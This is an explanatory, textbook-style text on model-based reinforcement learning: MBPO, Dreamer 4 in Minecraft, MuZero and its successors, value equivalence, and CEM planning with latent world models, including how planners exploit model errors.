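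On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, k = 1 gave much of the benefit, and slowly raising k to 15 worked best. Simulations of 200 steps were usable but gave worse policies, and simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. Janner and colleagues compared returns in the model and in the real task, and found no sign that the Hopper policy was exploiting errors in the model. Later methods vary the simulation length within a run. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), for example, adapts it to the model's uncertainty.

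### Where simulated steps do harm

MBPO's success depends on the benchmark. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran it on six tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both collections have similar simulated robots and use the same physics engine. MBPO beat SAC on every Gym task, but on six of the Control Suite tasks it never outperformed a random policy, although SAC learned them easily.

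MBPO without its simulated steps is SAC, so the simulated steps must have caused the failures. Another Dyna-style method, built on a different learner, failed in the same way. In the Gym tasks, the typical prediction error fell well below 25% of the size of the true outcome. In the Control Suite's hopper tasks, the error stayed above 100%, even for a single step. In the other failed tasks it was above 25%, but model error alone did not clearly explain those failures.

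*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traces part of the problem to predictions for actions that the agent had not taken, which could be unreliable even when the one-step error looked low. A repaired version of MBPO outperformed SAC on all the Control Suite tasks except two hopper tasks. The failures were therefore not inherent in Dyna, but a designer could hardly have predicted them from the Gym results.

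MBPO's savings also apply only to real steps. It performs 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, far more than SAC normally does, and it must train and run the model's networks too. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that one of their comparisons would have taken over 100 GPU-days with the original program, while their faster version took about four. The extra computation is worthwhile for a robot that wears out, but for planning with a fast, exact simulator, learning a model of the simulator would mostly add computation and errors.

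### How Dreamer 4 works

The Dreamer agents apply the same idea to camera images. They compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and learn to predict the next latent state and the reward. A policy network and a value network then train on simulated, or "imagined", sequences of latent states. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the target for the value network is

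R_t = r_t + γ × ((1 − λ) × v_{t+1} + λ × R_{t+1})

where r_t is the predicted reward, v_{t+1} is the value network's estimate for the next state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A high λ relies more on the imagined rewards, a low one more on the value network. At the end of the imagined sequence, the value estimate stands in for everything that would follow, so the sequence can be much shorter than the task.

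*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version of Dreamer, which used one configuration for more than 150 tasks. The agent also learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, but it had to play the real game for about 1,400 hours. Its successor, Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learns only from recordings and never plays the real game during training.

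The recordings are 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors, with the video, mouse movements and key presses. At 20 frames per second, that is about 180 million frames. Training has three phases:

1. World model: one network with 400 million parameters learns to compress frames. A second, with 1.6 billion parameters, learns to predict the next compressed frame from up to 192 earlier ones (9.6 seconds) and the player's actions.
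2. Imitation: the second network also learns to predict the contractors' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining an iron pickaxe.
3. Imagination: starting from recorded moments, the policy plays on inside the world model. Reinforcement learning improves the policy and a value network, while the world model stays fixed.

In the third phase, the algorithm makes the action at each imagined step more likely if the step turned out better than the value network predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. It ignores the size of the difference so that all tasks count equally.

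Several choices seem designed to keep the policy from learning behavior that works only in the model. A penalty keeps it close to the imitation policy, much like the penalty that keeps a language model close to its base model, so it mostly stays in situations that the recordings cover. The world model doesn't receive the agent's task as an input. If it did, it might learn that players who want a pickaxe usually get one, and predict success whatever the agent does. For similar reasons, the prediction training uses ordinary stretches of play rather than clips selected because they end in success.

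Dreamer 4 does not update its world model from the policy's mistakes, so it lacks the correction that let Dyna recover when its route was blocked. If the model wrongly predicts that some action produces iron, training cannot correct the error.

### What it achieved in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in the real game, over 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a large pretrained model for images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

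Earlier agents found diamonds too, but only after playing the real game:

| Agent | Contractor recordings | Web videos | Real play in training | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT, imitation only | 2,500 hours | 270,000 hours | None | No |
| OpenAI's VPT with reinforcement learning | 2,500 hours | 270,000 hours | 194,000 hours | Yes |
| Dreamer 3 | None | None | 1,400 hours | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours | None | None | 0.7% of episodes |

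(Dreamer 3 had an easier version of the game, with single commands for crafting.)

The success rate is only 0.7%, but imitation alone explains little of the progress at the difficult stages. Before the third phase, the same agent succeeded less often and took longer, and the difference grew with the difficulty of the item. This comparison is the paper's cleanest evidence that practice in the learned model helps, because the world model and the recordings are the same in both cases.

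However, Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play, so it did not have to plan 24,000 steps ahead. The designers supplied the order of the subtasks, using a fixed list of prompts during the test for which item to work on next, and the contractors' recordings supplied starting points all along the route. Both make exploration much easier, as saved states do in Montezuma's Revenge.

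### How good the world model is

To test Dreamer 4's world model separately from its policy, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model. Oasis often filled in a large structure after the player had placed a few blocks, so a policy trained there to build walls might learn to place three blocks and wait for the rest to appear. In Dreamer 4's model, inventory items sometimes change or become unclear, and the model may not retain anything that has been out of view for more than 9.6 seconds.

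The model also has to be fast, because the policy needs a new frame for every imagined step. It produces each frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several passes. Hafner and colleagues changed one part of the design after another, trained each version for 48 hours, and compared 20-second generated videos with real ones. A lower distance means that the videos are more alike:

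| Design | Frames per second on one GPU | Distance from real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| The same with 4 passes | 9.1 | 875 |
| Training for large denoising steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predicting clean frames directly, with more weight on less noisy inputs | 9.1 | 102 |
| Shorter training clips and cheaper attention to earlier frames | 28.9 | 91 |
| More detail per frame (final version) | 21.4 | 57 |

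Predicting clean frames helped most with long videos, where small errors otherwise build up from frame to frame. The simulation lemma describes this problem, although the distance measures how realistic the videos look, not whether the model predicts the right consequences of an action. The comparison also doesn't show how much each change improved the trained agent.

Most of the knowledge in the model can come from video without recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of prediction accuracy, and 100% on another. When it received actions only for Minecraft's normal world, it got about 76% to 80% of the full benefit in predicting the effects of actions in two other worlds that look very different. If this also holds for real video, a robot's designers would need relatively few recordings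 of the robot itself.

A world model makes c large in N × H × c + L, the formula for the computation needed to run a learner inside a model. At 21 frames per second, a million imagined steps take about 13 GPU-hours, though generating many sequences at once should be more efficient. Imagined steps are still easier to get than real ones, but a simple game simulator might run a million steps in a second. The model can be reset to any stored sequence of frames, so one could run SimGolf or RVFS in it. Their theorems would then apply to the policy's performance in the model's version of Minecraft.

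### Work since Dreamer 4

There appears to be no Dreamer 5 as of early December 2026. Hafner now heads Embo, a start-up that develops AI for general-purpose robots. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) reports that a small team backed by the company Reactor released an open reproduction of Dreamer 4's world model in July, including the training program and an account of what went wrong.

Robot policies can still be trained this way only if the model is accurate enough. Hafner and colleagues also trained their world model on robot videos, but in their test human operators, rather than a trained policy, steered the simulated arm to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes robot policies that do train inside a world model, with a small network that judges from each predicted state whether the task is complete. Its researchers considered a second world model, A2World,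 too inaccurate for optimising a policy, and used it only for rehearsal sequences of a fixed length, without a learned reward.

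## MuZero: search with a model learned for planning

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but learns its model from experience instead of receiving the rules. The model predicts only the rewards, values and action probabilities that the tree search uses. Dreamer 4's world model, by contrast, has to predict whole frames, including clouds and grass that don't affect whether the player gets a pickaxe.

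### Three networks and a hidden state

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

- The representation network h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into an array of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value.

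The search runs h once, on the current observation, and then uses only g and f. Every node below the root is therefore a hidden state that g computed, not an image or a board. The search can return to any of these nodes, so g works like a local simulator of the environment the network has learned.

AlphaZero also uses the rules to list legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero gets a list of legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on f, which learns to give illegal moves a low probability because they never occur in the training games. The search can continue past the end of a game, where f learns to keep predicting the final result.

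The search selects actions by AlphaZero's rule, with a slowly growing factor in place of the constant C. In each hidden state s, it takes the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · (1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653)/19,652))

Here Q is the action's average return so far, P is its probability according to f, N(s, a) is its number of visits, and N(s) is the total for all actions in s. The last factor hardly grows in short searches and is 1.29 after 800 visits. Atari rewards can have any size, so MuZero rescales Q so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1.

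### One search with two actions

Take a puzzle with the actions left and right, no discounting, and a total reward between 0 and 1, so we can skip the rescaling. At the root, f gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. In all other states, it gives each 0.5. Untried actions have a Q of 0, and ties go to left.

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Return | Left: visits, average | Right: visits, average |
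|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.40 | 1, 0.40 | 0, – |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | left, left | 0.20 | 2, 0.30 | 0, – |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | right | 0.80 | 2, 0.30 | 1, 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.23 | right, left | 0.90 | 2, 0.30 | 2, 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.18 | right, left, left | 0.85 | 2, 0.30 | 3, 0.85 |

In the third simulation, left scores 0.30 + 0.6 × √2/3 × 1.25 = 0.65 and right scores 0.4 × √2 × 1.25 = 0.71, so the search tries right for the first time. The dynamics network predicts an immediate reward of 0.1, and f gives the new state a value of 0.7, so the return is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. The fourth simulation goes one step further along the same path. The predicted reward for that step is 0 and the new state's value is 0.8, so the return is 0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.9.

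The search chose the action "right" in three of the five simulations, or 60%, although f gave it a probability of only 40%. During training, MuZero picks its real action at random according to these visit counts. The search called g once per simulation and took no steps in the real puzzle.

### What the networks learn from

MuZero stores the games it plays, together with the results of its searches. To train, it takes a position from a stored game, applies h, and then applies g five times with the five actions that followed in the game. At the starting position and after each action, it compares the networks' outputs with three targets:

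- The predicted reward should match the reward MuZero received in the game.
- The action probabilities should match the visit frequencies from the search at that position, such as 40% and 60% in the puzzle.
- The value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari, the target is u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν, where u₁ to u₁₀ are the next ten rewards and ν is the search's value estimate ten steps later.

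Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the sum of these errors. No term in the sum compares a hidden state with an observation, so the hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the screen. It doesn't have to correspond to a real position either. As Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, the agent can learn its own rules for the environment, based on what makes its planning most accurate.

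### Results in board games and Atari

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although it used a smaller network for each position. On 57 Atari games it used 50 simulations per decision. The scores below set random play to 0% and a human tester to 100%:

| Agent | Learned model | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
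| R2D2 | No | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | Yes | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | No | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

These were records in 2019, but they took 20 billion frames of experience, which is more than ten years of continuous play. MuZero Reanalyze needs less experience because it repeats the search on old games with the latest networks, which gives it new training targets without new play.

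MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Its model learns about rewards only from games in which MuZero received them, so planning with the model doesn't help MuZero find its first reward.

### When a wrong model is good enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) gave a theoretical account of such models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to every state. A model with rewards r̂ and probabilities P̂ is value equivalent to the environment for these sets if, for every policy π and function v in them and every state s,

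r̂(s, π) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, π) · v(s′) = r(s, π) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π) · v(s′)

One Bellman update must give the same result in the model as in the environment. The model can differ from the environment in any way that does not affect these results.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0.4 or a gamble that ends in a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0, with equal probability. A model predicts that the gamble always ends in a draw, worth 0.5, which never happens. The model's L1 error is 2, the largest possible, so the simulation lemma guarantees almost nothing. Yet the model gives the gamble its true expected value of 0.5, so a planner that uses the model makes the right choice and takes the gamble.

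If a loss is worth −1 instead, the gamble's true value is 0, but the model still gives 0.5, so the planner would wrongly reject the safe option. The model is value equivalent for the first set of values but not the second, so an agent that learned it for one task may not be able to reuse it for another.

Adding policies and functions leaves fewer acceptable models. With 100 states and four actions, a model has 40,000 transition probabilities. Requiring correct results for ten functions under every action gives only 4,000 equations, which usually leaves many possible models. With 100 linearly independent functions, only the true transition probabilities satisfy the equations.

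A small model can therefore use its limited capacity for what matters for planning. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained in the usual way, by maximizing the likelihood of the observed transitions. On two small grid problems and a pole-balancing task, planning with the value-equivalent models gave better policies, especially when the models were small.

In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. The model can then give irrelevant features any dynamics. In the example of the robot with a television in view, the model could freeze the film on one frame. They prove that if this requirement holds for every deterministic policy, an optimal policy for the model is also optimal in the environment.

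They also show, under mild assumptions, that reducing MuZero's training error reduces a bound on this kind of model error. But the guarantee of optimality requires the set to include *every* deterministic policy. If the set leaves out the best policy, the model may underestimate its value, and the planner may choose a worse one. MuZero's games come only from policies it has followed.

### Removing the search

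MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose actions during training and to choose actions in the final test. To measure what each use contributes, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained versions of MuZero without some of them. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. They set a random policy to 0% and full MuZero to 100%:

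| Search for training targets | Search for actions in training | Search in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from search during training, which provides better targets and leads the agent to more useful situations. By the end of training, the policy network has learned much of what the search found. Search at test time still helped a good deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm.

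Search also gave reasonable results when its trees were limited to two steps, even in Sokoban and Go. On these tasks, the value network evidently provides most of the information about later steps that a deeper search would.

Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents more simulations than they used in training. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the normal search, possibly because model errors build up along longer paths. But replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

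Using breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level before going deeper, hurt performance much more. It did far worse than the policy network alone, even with the real simulator. The simulator is exact, so the errors must have come from the value network, which had seen few of the states that unlikely actions lead to.

Planning also did little to help agents in unfamiliar environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and hurt beyond that. Search with the real simulator helped more, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. An exact model is therefore not enough outside the training distribution if the search still depends on value and policy networks that are unreliable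 there.

The original MuZero experiments showed a similar difference between games. In full-size Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, 100 times as long as in training, and at every search time it matched AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at about 100 simulations. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that planners for other learned models needed from 3.3% to 80% of their usual search to do about as well as they did with all of it.

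### Policies the model has not seen

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined the learned model itself in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all environments without randomness. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward those actions earned in the real environment.

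The predictions for MuZero's own policy were almost perfect over a few steps but got worse towards the end of the range used in training, which was ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

They next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the same agent's later, better policies. The theory of value equivalence allows for this problem, in which a planner can't find a better policy because the model gives that policy the wrong value.

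To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search relied on the model's own predictions. In some searches, they also gave all actions equal probabilities instead of using those from f. Without guidance from f, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than search in the real environment did, and it brought no improvement in Breakout.

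Besides saving computation as in AlphaZero, the action probabilities in MuZero therefore keep the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. This limits model exploitation, but it also limits how much a single search can improve the policy.

He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the networks a better representation of values and policies, rather than by finding new plans. Results from Hamrick et al. suggest that search may also help because it needs to find only a slightly better policy each time. MuZero then plays with that policy, collects data about it and corrects the model before the next improvement. This would explain why search is so useful during training and why the same model is a poor basis for planning something new. It also means that MuZero, like Dyna, depends on continued access to the real environment. However, the evidence comes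 from three small tasks and from a search without MuZero's usual value network.

### Random events

MuZero's dynamics network always returns the same next state for the same hidden state and action. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how this can mislead a search when the environment is random.

Suppose a door hides either a friendly dog or a dangerous one, with equal probability. After opening it, the agent sees which dog it is, then pets the friendly one for a reward of 1 or walks away from the dangerous one for a reward of 0. In the recorded games, "open, then pet" always earns 1, because a trained agent pets only friendly dogs. A model given only the actions therefore learns to predict 1 for this sequence. The search then overestimates the value of opening the door, which is 0.5 on average, and may choose it over a safe option worth 0.6. MuZero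 still did surprisingly well on random problems, partly because its action probabilities can steer the search away from misleading branches.

Stochastic MuZero, from *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* by Antonoglou et al. (2022), divides each step into two parts. One network computes an "afterstate", the situation after the agent's action but before the random event. Another predicts the probability of each possible event, and the model represents each event by a code. In the number puzzle 2048, for example, the afterstate is the board after the player slides the tiles, and the code stands for the new tile that appears. The search chooses the actions but draws the codes at random. In the door example, the search can plan a different response to each dog and so find the correct value of 0.5.

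Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and the game 2048, and played Go as well as MuZero did. It averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022).

Random models create a new problem in training, which Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. MuZero's value error compares one predicted outcome with one recorded outcome. In the gamble between 1 and 0, a perfect random model samples its own win or loss, which differs from the recorded one half the time, so its squared error averages 0.5. The false model that always predicts a draw, worth 0.5, averages only 0.25, so training favours it.

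This resembles the double-sampling problem that SimGolf solves with resets, but here the extra randomness comes from the model, which the agent can sample as many times as needed. Voelcker and colleagues estimate the variance from several samples and subtract it. They also recommend training the value network separately. Otherwise, even with a perfect model, training pairs predicted wins with recorded losses, which pulls the values of both towards 0.5.

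In tests on simulated robots, the correction clearly improved a MuZero-style learner on humanoid tasks but made less difference on tasks with a four-legged robot. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under continuity conditions, even a random environment has some deterministic model that gives the right expected value one step ahead, as the "draw" does for the gamble. The door example shows why being right one step ahead may not be enough when the agent can react to what happens.

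### EfficientZero and later successors

The training error of EfficientZero, from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), also includes the squared difference between the hidden state that g predicts and the one that h computes from the actual next observation. This lets the model learn from every step, including those without rewards, and it still doesn't have to reconstruct the screen.

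After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero averaged 190% of the human score on 26 Atari games, with a median of 116%. DQN, an older deep Q-learning agent, averaged 220%, with a median of 96%, after 500 times as much play. EfficientZero's extra target may conflict with value equivalence in random environments. Voelcker and colleagues point out that it pushes a deterministic model towards the average of the possible next hidden states, and the value of that average state generally differs from the average value of the possible states.

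*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. The search cannot list every possible continuous action, so it samples some. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that EfficientZero V2 outperformed DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks.

COMET, described in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026), goes further in predicting what the agent sees. It divides an image into objects, keeps a separate list of numbers for each, and learns to predict how each list changes. Its policy and value networks learn which objects matter for the decision. Across eight visual tasks, including robot manipulation, COMET had a higher average score early in training than the methods it was compared with. The part that recognises objects is trained beforehand on random play and then stays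 fixed, so objects that appear only later in a task could be a problem.

Other work reduces the time a search takes. MuZero has to apply g one step at a time along each path. *TransZero* (2025) replaces g with a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. The transformer can compute a whole subtree at once. On two sets of simple tasks, this made planning up to 11 times faster without requiring more experience.

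## Choosing actions by search in latent world models

MuZero's networks learn to predict the rewards of one task, so a new task requires new training. Another family of planners is given a picture of the desired result, such as a photo of a block in its new position, and searches for actions that produce it. These planners use this search instead of a policy trained in imagination, as in Dreamer 4, or a search tree, as in MuZero.

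These planners use a latent world model, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a latent state, as in Dreamer. The predictor takes a latent state and a short block of actions and returns the next latent state. Both can learn from recordings without rewards. The planner gives a sequence of actions a the cost

cost(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖²

where ẑ(a) is the latent state that the predictor reaches at the end of the sequence, and z_goal is the encoded goal image. A low cost means that the model expects the actions to end in something that looks like the goal.

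Three such models differ mainly in their encoders:

- DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an existing image encoder, without changing it, and learns only the predictor.
- LeWorldModel learns a small encoder and a predictor together from the images of a task.
- V-JEPA 2 learns its encoder from a large collection of videos. Its robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, has a billion parameters and learned from recordings of real robot arms.

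### The cross-entropy method

In Push-T, a standard test in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, a plan has 25 actions of two numbers each. Trying every combination of 50 numbers is impossible, so most planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s. With DINO-WM's settings for Push-T, it works as follows:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each of the 50 numbers, with a standard deviation of 1.
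2. Draw 300 action sequences.
3. Run each sequence through the predictor, in five steps of five actions, and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost. Set the mean and standard deviation of each number to those of the 30.
5. Repeat from step 2 until 30 rounds are complete, and return the final means as the plan.

One plan therefore takes 9,000 sequences and 45,000 predictor steps.

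Suppose a plan is a single number and the best value is 2. CEM first draws −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. The best two have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35, and CEM uses these to draw the next values. If the best two of those are 1.6 and 1.8, the mean rises to 1.7 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1. The best value is then three standard deviations from the mean, and the search may settle before reaching it. Larger samples make this less likely, but CEM has no step for returning to a region it has left.

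### Replanning

Small prediction errors add up over 25 actions, so most planners carry out only part of a plan, then replan from the new image. Engineers call this model predictive control. For example, *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) uses CEM with 200 sequences and ten rounds, carries out the first five of 25 actions, and replans up to 30 times. On one GPU, each replan takes about 0.12 seconds with LeWorldModel and 3 seconds with DINO-WM, which has a much larger latent state.

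Replanning helps a lot when each search is small. In one comparison from *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), it raised success from 61.8% to 89.6% in a maze and from 12.5% to 36.1% on Push-T. But part of this gain comes from the extra computation. A single search on Push-T that used as many sequences as all the replans together solved 70 of 144 problems (48.6%), compared with 52 (36.1%) for replanning.

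The success rates below come from Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, for DINO-WM, from Li and colleagues for LeWorldModel, and from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, for V-JEPA 2-AC:

| World model | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Push-T | 92% |
| DINO-WM | Wall (reaching a point through a door) | 91% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 98% |
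| LeWorldModel | Push-T | 85% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 71% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (pointing a two-jointed arm) | 82% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom (like Wall) | 91% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | RoboCasa (reaching for and picking up a bottle) | 89% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models. The RoboCasa tasks are so short that standing still solves 77% of them. Success also depends heavily on how far away the goal is. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du et al., 2026) moved the Push-T goal from 25 to 75 steps ahead, and success fell from 74% to 28% for DINO-WM and from 88% to 12% for LeWorldModel.

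### Model exploitation

Like a policy trained in a learned model, a search tends to settle on actions that the model overrates. The predicted cost of a plan is its real cost plus an error. The plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to be one whose cost the model underestimates, and the underestimate is likely to be larger when the planner compares more plans. Jia and colleagues show that if N plans have the same real cost and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the model underestimates the chosen plan's cost by about σ × √(2 ln N). With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.34 for 300 plans and 0.43 for 9,000.

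CEM can do worse than this, because each round samples new plans near those whose cost the model underestimated. At first, a stronger optimiser finds plans that are actually better. Once the remaining differences in real cost are smaller than the model's errors, it mostly finds plans whose cost the model underestimates.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by carrying out CEM's plan after every round, each time from the same starting state. With DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

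They traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions change only half as much as the images show, so the model underestimates how far an action moves the agent. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. Wall is therefore an extreme case, but not the only one. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that earlier plans had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

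The usual tests can hide the problem. DINO-WM's standard settings for Wall stop the search after ten rounds, just before the plans get worse, and then replan. Under these settings, Tian and colleagues measured 88% success after the second plan.

The predicted cost distinguished failed from successful plans on Wall no better than chance, since CEM had made it low for both. Checking the plan's actions against the predicted states worked better. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. If the plan's actions add up to something else, the planner adds a penalty to the cost. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without changing the world model. The check did not significantly improve success for planners that rarely lost good plans, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

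### Whether planners exploit errors that stay the same

A random error that changes every time should be harder to exploit than a fixed one. Song and Lee (2026) tested this in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* with rounding errors, which they could control exactly. They rounded the numbers inside a world model to a few bits, as one might to run it on a robot's small computer.

Suppose two plans have real costs of 0.30 and 0.32, and rounding lowers the second to 0.27. With ordinary rounding, the second plan has the lower computed cost in every iteration of the search, so CEM moves towards it. If the program adds a new random offset before each rounding, the rounding error helps the second plan in some iterations and hurts it in others.

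Song and Lee compared several versions with TD-MPC2, a world model with learned rewards and values whose planner also refines its samples over several rounds. The table shows the average loss of success over the 19 combinations of robot task and number of bits in which ordinary rounding did clear damage:

| Rounding | Loss of success |
|---|---|
| To the nearest value | 44.6 points |
| Random offsets, fixed for an episode | 50.1 points |
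| Random offsets, fixed for one decision | 34.9 points |
| Random offsets, redrawn at every prediction, different for each plan | 29.2 points |
| Random offsets, redrawn at every prediction, the same for all plans | 4.0 points |

All the random versions make errors of the same typical size, so error size can't explain the differences between them. Redrawing the offsets between rounds keeps the search from favoring a plan that scored well by chance, and using the same offsets for all plans within a round keeps the comparison fair. Ordinary rounding often had a smaller one-step prediction error than the random versions, even though it reduced performance more. On one pick-and-place task, its error was 0.22 and it lost 37.8 points, while the best random version had an error of 0.39 and lost 7.8.

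The evidence is weaker outside these tasks. The random version removed at least half the damage in four of five cases with DINO-WM, but in only five of 12 cases on another set of simulated robots, and it worsened performance on one walking task. A network's learned errors are also harder to resample than rounding errors, and the closest equivalent is to use several separately trained networks. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues raised success from 39% to 61% by penalising plans on which five predictors disagreed.

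### How much search is enough

A shorter search may be sufficient. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li and colleagues started with 300 sequences per plan and increased the number until they were 95% confident that the success rate was within two percentage points of the full search's. The full search usually used 9,000 sequences. They then fixed the number and tested it on 100 new episodes. Across 16 combinations of model and task, the planners needed an average of 30% of the sequences in the full search, and in 14 combinations their success rate was at most two points lower than the full search's.

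On Cube, LeWorldModel needed only 13% of the full search and solved 74% of the problems, compared with 71% using the full search. On Reacher, it needed 80% of the full search. Designers therefore have to measure how much search each task needs. Li and colleagues also found that planners wasted time by encoding the same two images again in every round. Storing the encodings made one planner up to 2.45 times faster without changing its actions.

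### When choosing among candidates helps

When a robot policy already produces good actions, a planner can draw several suggestions from it and pick the best. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* with Cosmos Policy, a network, built from a video model, that generates actions, future images and a value estimate together. In each of 263 situations from simulated kitchen tasks, they drew eight candidate action sequences, carried out the first 16 actions of each, and let the ordinary policy finish the task.

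Choosing the candidate with the highest estimated value gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than choosing at random. Even choosing with knowledge of the outcomes gained only about 1.4 points, which could be chance. In 82% of the situations, all eight candidates led to the same outcome. With only two trials per candidate, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit, but it shows that a better value estimate would not have helped much here.

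A search has more to choose between when each decision is larger, such as a subtask of picking up a particular object. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) searches over such subtasks. When the robot's first suggestion is uncertain, a language model proposes several subtasks, a world model predicts an image of each result, and a value network scores the images. The search keeps the best few sequences and extends them. Cai and colleagues report that this improved the choice of the next subtask and success on real tasks of up to 12 minutes, such as making tea.

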